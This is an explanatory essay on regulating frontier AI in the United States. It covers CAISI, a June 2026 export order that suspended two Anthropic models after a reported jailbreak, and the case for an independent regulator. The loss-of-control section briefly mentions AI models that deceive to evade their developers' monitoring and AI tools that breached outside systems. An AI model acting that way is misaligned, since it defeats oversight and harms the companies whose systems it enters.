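# Independent Regulators for Frontier AI and Why Large AI Firms May Welcome Clear Rules

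## What frontier AI is and how governments can regulate it

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws, agreements and official decisions through which governments try to limit the dangers of the most capable AI models. Most disputes about it are over who should decide whether a company may release such a model, and by what rules. In the United States, the company nearly always decides. In June 2026, however, the federal government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models out of public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank. Some critics of the current system want an independent regulator, a permanent public body that gets its powers from statute, has some protection from political and industry pressure, and applies the same published rules to every company. Others would leave the decision to presidents and ministers, who can deal with each case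 as it arises.

### Frontier models and their dangers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, explain a contract and plan a journey, so a program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however well it reads them. The Center for American Progress describes the models that current federal policy covers as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". This definition keeps up with the technology, but it makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether a law applies to it. Lawmakers have therefore tended to define frontier models by the amount of computation used in training, which engineers can count before training ends, when nobody can yet measure how dangerous the model will be. California's 2025 statute sets the threshold at 10^26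 arithmetical operations, and the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk" above 10^25. Computation is still only a proxy, because better training methods get more capability out of the same amount, and a fixed threshold will then miss models that matter.

The developer is the company that trains a frontier model and decides on its release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the leading American ones.

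Regulators are mainly concerned with four dangers, of which cyberattack is the most immediate. Models can now find flaws in software and write the code that exploits them. Lawyers at the firm DWT report that in 2026 Google's threat analysts identified, for the first time, an attacker using an AI-developed technique against an undisclosed flaw, the kind for which defenders have no fix ready.

The worry about biological weapons is that a model might coach someone without laboratory training through the practical steps where an amateur trying to grow a dangerous pathogen would usually fail. Evaluators call this help "uplift", meaning what the model adds to what the user could already do. One example of how they try to measure it comes from chemistry, where the same worry arises. Scale AI built a test with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that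 tests models by agreement with developers. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the test has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Roughly 30 frontier models got about half of them right, and the best got 67%. Models often recognised that a question had a harmful use and answered it anyway. The test measures the models' knowledge, not what a novice could make with their help.

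Loss of control means that a model acts against its developer's intentions and the developer fails to prevent it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill in Congress, lists loss of control among its "critical safety incidents", along with the theft of a model and a model's use of deception to evade its developer's monitoring.

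The last danger is AI that speeds up AI research. A developer could have its current model write the training code and run the experiments for the next one, which would then arrive sooner and could take over more of the work on its own successor. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that this could become a runaway loop, and that some experts think superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Even a much milder speed-up would be a problem for regulators, because a rule that takes two years to write may come into force several model generations too late.

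### Four tools of government

Governments can address these dangers through voluntary agreements, executive orders, agency rules or statutes. The table describes how each works in American practice, from the least binding to the most.

| Tool | Who makes it | How fast | Who can undo it | Can a court review it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The companies and officials who sign | Days or weeks | Any signatory, by walking away | Rarely, since it seldom creates a legal duty |
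| Executive order | The president alone | Days or weeks | The same president or a successor, by a new order; Congress, by statute | Yes, on whether the president had the power, often through a challenge to the agency that carries out the order |
| Agency rule | An agency, under powers from Congress | Usually a year or more | The agency, by repeating the procedure; Congress, by statute | Yes, on the agency's powers, procedure and reasons |
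| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses over a veto | Months to many years | Congress, by another statute | Yes, on whether it fits the Constitution |

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement. ("Super intelligence" is the term that President Trump has told federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".) OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page text on September 29, 2026, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking others in unintended ways, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A company that dismissed its auditor would break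 this promise but would face no legal penalty under the accord itself. The advantage of a voluntary agreement is speed, since six competing companies and the president agreed on this one while Congress had not agreed on any AI rules.

An executive order is an instruction to the president's own officials. It can bind a private company only where Congress or the Constitution has already given the president some power over that company. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report their safety tests to the government. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* notes that Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote or a public hearing to do so. In his own order of June 2, 2026, Trump asks developers for early access to new models and disclaims any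 intention of requiring licenses.

Such orders are a form of executive action, which also includes a president's or minister's letters and agreements under existing powers. Case-by-case action is executive action aimed at one company or model without a published standard that applies to everyone.

Agencies make rules through a procedure called rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal, takes comments from anyone, answers the serious ones, and issues a final rule with its reasons. Anyone the rule harms can then sue, and judges will strike it down if the reasoning is arbitrary or the agency has exceeded its authority under the statute. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means instead of deferring to the agency's reading. An agency that tried to govern frontier models under an old law written for other purposes would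 therefore have a weak legal case. Rulemaking is slow, but this has the advantage of making rules harder to repeal, since a new administration must normally go through the same procedure and give reasons for the change.

Finally, Congress can pass laws that create new legal duties for developers and give an agency the power to enforce them, which a president cannot do alone. Legislation is also the hardest tool to use. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that Trump still opposed regulation.

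### What a regulator does that legislatures and courts do not

If Congress did pass such a statute, it would still have to leave most of the detail to somebody else, as it did with cars. In 1966, Congress called for practicable and objective car safety standards, but did not specify how hard a dashboard may strike a passenger. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) now decides that. Its staff crash cars carrying dummies into walls, publish the measurements and use them to write national standards, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) describes.

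Courts generally act after harm has occurred. A judge rules on a dispute that someone else has brought, using the evidence the parties present, and does not normally send engineers into a factory to see how a company tests its brakes. A regulator can examine a firm before anyone complains. It also decides individual cases, such as whether a car model has a defect that its maker must repair, and it can penalize firms that ignore it.

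So a single body writes the detailed rules, checks whether firms follow them, decides doubtful cases and punishes violations. For frontier AI, Congress might require developers to keep the risk of catastrophe low, while the regulator's staff would decide which tests count as evidence, review the results, and judge whether a particular developer had done enough. Combining these roles allows for speed and expertise, but it also puts a good deal of power in one place, so American law requires agencies to follow set procedures and lets the losing side appeal to a court.

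### Independence from politicians and independence from industry

People who call for an "independent" regulator may mean independence from politicians or from industry. Independence from politicians means that a president or minister cannot dictate the regulator's decisions or dismiss its members for unwelcome ones. The classic safeguard is removal protection, a rule that members can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Independence from industry means that the supervised firms do not steer the regulator's decisions through money, the promise of later jobs, or being the only source of information it needs.

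A regulator can be independent of politicians without being independent of the industry it regulates, and the reverse is also possible. The president can fire the head of NHTSA at will, so that agency lacks political independence however firmly it treats carmakers. Members of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress set up in 1887 to regulate the railroads, were protected from removal, but many economists concluded that the commission spent much of its life sheltering the railroads from competition. Protecting a regulator from the White House does not in itself protect it from the companies, and it may even prevent the president, one of the few people with the standing to do so, from overruling a regulator that has grown too close to them.

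### The United States and CAISI

The federal government has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but no federal statute specifically governs frontier models. The blog post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as saying that no federal agency "has clear authority to step in when something goes wrong". Several states have passed their own laws, and the European Union has an AI Office with powers over developers.

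The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. It signed its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already explained the idea at an awards ceremony: the office would check models for safety, but "we're not going to regulate it", as ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes him. By October 2026 the office had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older acronym is still more familiar.

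NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the office's official mandate, which is to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and help industry write voluntary standards. The office also assesses foreign systems. Recent work listed by NIST includes an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and advice on how to prepare for incidents during training. The office needs no permission to test a downloadable model, but it needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased American one. A developer who refuses, or who releases the model before the tests are over, faces no penalty from the office, which cannot demand documents, delay a release or fine anyone.

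CAISI is also small and unsettled. A November 2026 Associated Press investigation, carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. IFP, a think tank that wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, puts the current budget at $15 million and the need at $84 million or more. On either budget figure, CAISI has less than a fifth of what IFP says it needs. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in since. By August members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. On November 24 it did issue draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), but this covers how to measure uplift and gives the public no information about any particular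 model.

CAISI looks weak on both kinds of independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the request. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others think that moving closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. So far there is no public evidence of either effect. The doubt about CAISI's independence from industry is better supported, because its mandate is to be industry's "primary point of contact" in government and to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, which makes it an advocate for the companies whose models it tests.

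The House Science Committee voted in June 2026 to advance a bill that would establish CAISI in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The law would make it harder for a later administration to abolish the office. To become a regulator, CAISI would also need Congress to give it binding authority over developers.

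## How a US export order took two AI models offline in June 2026

On the evening of June 12, 2026, Anthropic switched off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers because of a Commerce Department letter imposing export controls. The department had never before used export controls to cut off access to an AI model. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed his executive order on frontier models, which disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department lifted the controls with another letter after 18 days.

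### The executive order of June 2

Trump almost signed a tougher version of the order on May 21. AI executives had already been invited to the Oval Office when the White House called off the ceremony, after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, former White House "AI czar" David Sacks and others. Lennett (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump said he changed course because he did not want a "blocker" in the way of the American lead over China.

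The order he signed twelve days later was nearly identical to the draft. It gives the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft, though some in the industry had wanted 14. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, noted that the order also added the Commerce Secretary to the list of people whom the officials in charge must consult.

Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) is the part that concerns developers. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic-intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". The tests measure only hacking ability, so the order would not cover a model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers. The threshold is also secret, so a developer cannot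 work out alone whether its next model will cross it and has to ask.

Officials also had 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework. A developer could use it to find out whether a model in training was likely to count as covered, give the government early access to the model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model before everyone else. The 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public might wait much longer.

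Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what officials may do under that section, and Section 5 preserves any authority other laws already give a department. One of those laws is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Commerce used ten days later.

### The launch of Fable 5 and the letter of June 12

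Anthropic released both models, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on June 9. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of vetted organizations could use it, to defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for the public. Its main protection is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests as well, so that a minor jailbreak would unlock only things that were probably safe anyway.

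Before the model's public release, American officials, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to the company said the government had approved the launch, Reuters reported in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). If so, the approval gave Anthropic no legal protection, because no law provided for such an approval.

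On Friday, June 12, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way through Fable's guardrails, PBS reported. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. Tense calls between Anthropic and senior officials followed, and at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, as quoted in a Bloomberg story carried by News Times (2026), required Anthropic to apply for an individual license before any export of either model until further notice. The requirement applied to every country and every foreign national, including those inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for a breach.

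The order still allowed American citizens and permanent residents to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time. Email addresses and credit cards don't show citizenship, and each foreign user the company missed might have counted as a violation. So Anthropic cut off all users worldwide.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

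Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tell one company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The notice takes effect immediately, without the public comment that rulemaking involves. BIS has mostly used these notices on semiconductors, for instance to make an American chip-equipment maker get a license before it sells to certain Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls such notices familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

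Lutnick cited two provisions. A regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, lets BIS require a license where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. A statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

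Neither provision fits the letter well. The regulation concerns particular users in particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to all foreigners. The law firm Mayer Brown found no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds, though it accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign spies some basis (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The statute has its own interagency and public-notice process. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed it, in a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

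The larger dispute is over the word "export". Under the long-standing "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer in Texas who gives a controlled design to a Chinese colleague has, under the rule, exported it to China. But the rule requires a release of technology, and it is doubtful that a person chatting with Fable 5 receives any. The user gets text back, while the model's weights, the billions of numbers that would let someone else run a copy, stay on the servers.

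*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control. The model's weights are the clearest case because they are technology in the ordinary sense, but a control on them would apply to Anthropic's foreign employees and hardly any customers. The model's dangerous outputs are a harder case. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. The hardest case is access to the running model, which is what Lutnick restricted.

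The government's own record weakens its case that export law covers remote access. BIS issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and all three were still on its website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

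The government's best reply is probably that access to a model is a kind of release, because a competitor can extract the technology through distillation, training a rival model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious reconstruction should make access to a model a release when it does not do so for a program.

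This seems right about access, but it does not defeat the theory about outputs, because nobody needs to reconstruct anything from finished attack code. Lutnick's order, however, covered the two models as a whole and did not specify any outputs. Rozenshtein had called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he said so on the morning of June 15, before the text of the letter was public.

### What each side said had happened

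The administration said that the safeguards had failed badly and that the company would not act. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gives the fullest version of the government's case. Officials told the outlet that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave users of Fable 5 the full hacking abilities of the restricted model. Sacks, who had left government by then, called the result a usable cyber weapon and wrote that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the letter, cites an official who said the administration had first tried to get the company to pause the release. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours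 to work with us".

Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could find. A source close to the company said that officials gave no technical details in their first call and only asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything, as well as an official's claim that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been out of reach at a wellness retreat.

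Anthropic has produced better evidence than US officials about how serious the flaw was. After two weeks of work with the government and Amazon, it reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese rival, Kimi K2.7. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it named the models, and anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Officials used strong words with reporters but gave no comparable detail. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking for the restrictions to end.

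Whether Anthropic refused to cooperate is less clear, and the two versions may describe the same calls. If officials want a model down within 90 minutes, a company that asks to see the evidence first will seem to them to be refusing, though it can truthfully say it never declined to fix a fault. Trump's own comments did not support his officials' version. In an interview posted on June 19, he said that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and responded very quickly, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

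### The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation

Some observers suspected a grudge, because the administration had already punished Anthropic once that year. The company had prohibited the military from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 and March 3, Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security. They ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued on March 9 (Beck, 2026, *Anthropic Sues Defense Department Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*).

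Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation on August 27. She held that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and that invoking national security did not give it a "blank check" to retaliate, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). By then, the government had submitted its written justification for the designation. Lin wrote of this justification, "The record is slim," in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* reported that the government would probably fight the ruling.

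Lin ruled on the Pentagon's conduct, not the Commerce letter, but her decision makes it more plausible that retaliation played some part in June. Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose them on other models with similar abilities. But the alarm came from Amazon, an Anthropic investor with little reason to want the company harmed. Officials were also worried about more than one developer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that in late June they asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This was a request, whereas the letter to Anthropic threatened prosecution.

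### The lawsuit and the lifting of the controls

Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). Legion is a small litigation-technology company with employees in Canada who had lost the use of Fable 5. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

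Three days later, in a second letter, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again. The letter did not change Fable 5's status, so the model with fewer safeguards returned first, presumably because officials knew who would be using it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that talks had produced "significant progress". Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reports that he also reserved the right to change the license requirements again if circumstances changed.

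On June 30, Anthropic learned from a third letter that a license was "no longer required" for either model (Cybersecurity News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was back the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests.

Anthropic had made several promises and one technical change, which was to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also refuses harmless requests more often during routine programming. Researchers from CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is unclear how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to lift the controls.

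The company also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It promised to report significant jailbreaks quickly, offered staff and computing power for joint research, and said it would work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry. Lutnick had mentioned a commitment of this kind in his letter of June 26. None of these commitments is a published test that another developer could try to pass. The four members of Congress had asked which criteria would determine when the controls would be lifted, and who would make the decision.

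The withdrawal also took away most of what Legion wanted from the judge. Courts normally dismiss a case once the order under attack is gone, and the judge appears not to have ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Commerce can therefore use the same theory again.

### The unpublished framework and the September accord

The voluntary framework that Trump ordered on June 2 was ready by its August deadline, a White House official said, but the administration would not publish it. The order had classified the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. The official said the government need not broadcast everything that is unclassified (Axios, 2026, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). On August 4, officials went through the text at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations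 called the secrecy "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Outsiders know the contents only through leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. It covers closed models, whose weights the developer doesn't release, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that neither of these two conditions was clearly defined. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days of review by officials from several agencies. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where even the company's own employees have limited access. If this limit applies to all internal use, it would be a stronger measure than the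 word "voluntary" suggests, since developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it.

The framework appears to exclude models with downloadable weights, including the Chinese releases that worry Washington most, though their developers were unlikely to volunteer them for review. American companies that publish their weights are unsure whether the exclusion helps them, because they avoid a review but fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that look government-approved.

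By September the government had shifted its attention from jailbreaks to AI agents that broke into outside systems on their own. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, Amodei called on the industry to slow down, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax" early in the month, then signed the voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies on September 29.

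Under the accord, each company is to hire outside auditors, set up internal controls on its models, give a dedicated team the power to oversee them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' findings. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Some of the companies were already doing part of what they promised. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was only a start (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

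All four steps are for the companies to take. None sets out when the government may stop a release or what evidence it must show first, so the accord would not have prevented the June 12 letter and does not prevent another.

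## The case for a standing regulator and the case for executive action

The June order drew criticism both from people who want a powerful new agency and from people who think licensing would ruin the industry. Many in both camps asked Congress to write a procedure into law. The case for leaving such decisions to the president is also serious, even though the Fable 5 affair reflected badly on that approach.

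### What critics of the June order proposed

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, two think tanks wary of regulation, had already opposed a White House adviser's idea of an "FDA for AI". Such an agency would license models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. In *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* (2026), they called the June order far worse, comparing it to the FDA telling everyone, without explanation, to stop drinking milk. They expected companies to hold back new models for fear of the next order, and they asked Congress to pass a statute with clear standards, administered by civilians. They also suspected that Anthropic might eventually gain, because it could now offer formal licensing as the sensible replacement for the order.

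The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* asked the Commerce Department to publish criteria at once and Congress to enact them later. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, what separates a bug that needs a patch from a national emergency, what notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. A suspension order would lapse after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

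Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants a standing AI regulator, not just a procedure for emergencies. Before the June order, he told the Bucks County Beacon that AI needed a regulator like those for electricity, nuclear power and aviation. In September, Khanna (2026) put such an agency first among five demands, which also included certification before release and criminal penalties for releasing an uncertified model. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by the end of that month he was planning a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist. Khanna is mainly worried about catastrophe, not the treatment of Anthropic, and his agency might well stop more releases than Commerce has.

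Even the administration considered a standing body. In July, a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal (2026) described a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop for an independent regulator under the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI executives had complained that the government's recent interventions were ad hoc. The September accord created no such regulator. In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three bills in Congress would each set up a standing regulator inside the Commerce Department. Such a regulator would hardly be independent, since it would sit in the department that issued the June letter.

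Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, thinks Congress is not ready to choose between these approaches and wants a bipartisan commission to settle what the government's role should be, as commissions did after the Cold War and the September 11 attacks.

### Published standards and equal treatment

A published standard lets developers check their own models before release and lets outsiders judge whether officials applied it fairly. Neither was possible in June. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

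Nobody yet knows how to write much of the standard. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), criticizing one proposed federal framework, noted that evaluators have no agreed way to measure loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even the ability to help with hacking and weapons. A regulator set up tomorrow could not reliably distinguish safe models from dangerous ones, but it could publish rules on who decides, what evidence counts, how soon the company sees that evidence and when an order ends. These rules need no new science, and much of what went wrong in June was procedural.

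Published rules would also let a company compare its treatment with a rival's. The R Street Institute pointed out that the jailbreak that prompted the June order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but Commerce took no action against that model. Officials used a different method for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, approving its first users one by one, according to Gao (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. The unpublished August framework creates another inequality, because the large companies have seen it and most small ones have not. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to release it, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*.

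An agency can have favorites too. Londoño accuses the FDA of ordering extra reviews of some drugs for political reasons. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, replies that what happened in June was already capture, because the outcome depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". Rasser, who wants Congress to build a review agency out of CAISI, concludes that the agency's risk of capture is strictly lower. That claim is too strong, because a permanent agency also gives companies one office to lobby for decades. The better argument is that favoritism is easier to prove when the agency has published both its standard and its earlier decisions.

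### Expertise and reasons that a court can review

To check a claimed jailbreak quickly, the government needs people who already know the model. Rasser reports that CAISI has carried out more than 40 evaluations and has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so its staff could compare a new claim with earlier results. In June, though, no law required Commerce to consult them before it acted. The Atlantic Council proposes that the department be allowed to restrict a model only after CAISI issues a written finding.

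A standing office needs more than permanence to build expertise. CAISI is a standing office, but it has only about 30 staff by Rasser's count. Kornbluh (2026) points out in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* that the FDA spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs, about 200 times CAISI's budget. An executive office with enough money, higher pay and steady leadership could learn as much as an independent one. This supports funding a permanent technical staff, whether in an executive office or an independent regulator.

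The argument about courts depends more on the statute. Judges can overturn an ordinary agency decision for poor reasoning, which gives officials a reason to check their facts before they act. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most decisions under it from this kind of review, so Anthropic's customer Legion had to show that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, not just that it had reasoned badly. Congress could give developers ordinary review by writing it into a new law on frontier models.

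Courts can already restrain executive action, as Anthropic's victory over the Pentagon showed, but that ruling came more than five months after the company sued. The June order lasted 18 days, so judicial review would help a company facing a similar order only if the statute required judges to rule within days. Judges who have to rule that quickly usually defer to officials on national security. Written reasons would probably do more good by influencing officials than by leading judges to overturn orders.

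### Commitments that outlast an administration

The remaining argument concerns promises. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government which always does what is best at the moment can get worse results than one bound by a rule, even if its officials are well informed and want only the public good.

One of their examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is for nobody to build there. But if people do build, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this will build even if the government has firmly said it will not help. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best to carry out.

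The mathematics needs only two periods. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and S the benefit to society, which depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly by guessing π₂. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how they respond. When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, so an official who wants the most benefit from then on picks the π₂ at which

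∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

A government that could bind itself from the start would pick the π₂ at which

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁] = 0

The added term measures how the expected policy changes what people do beforehand, and what that change is worth to society. If the term is zero, the two policies are the same. In the flood plain example it is large, because a credible refusal to build levees would have stopped people from building houses there.

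A government that can revise every decision cannot make credible promises or threats to AI developers, because it may later be harsher or more lenient than it said. Suppose officials promise a developer a week to fix any flaw it reports. Once they know of a flaw, suspending the model looks safer to them than waiting. The developer foresees this and keeps quiet, so officials learn of fewer flaws. Or suppose they threaten to withdraw any model with weak safeguards. By the time they find a weakness, banks and hospitals depend on the model, and withdrawing it would do more harm than leaving it up. A developer that expects this has less reason to spend money on safeguards.

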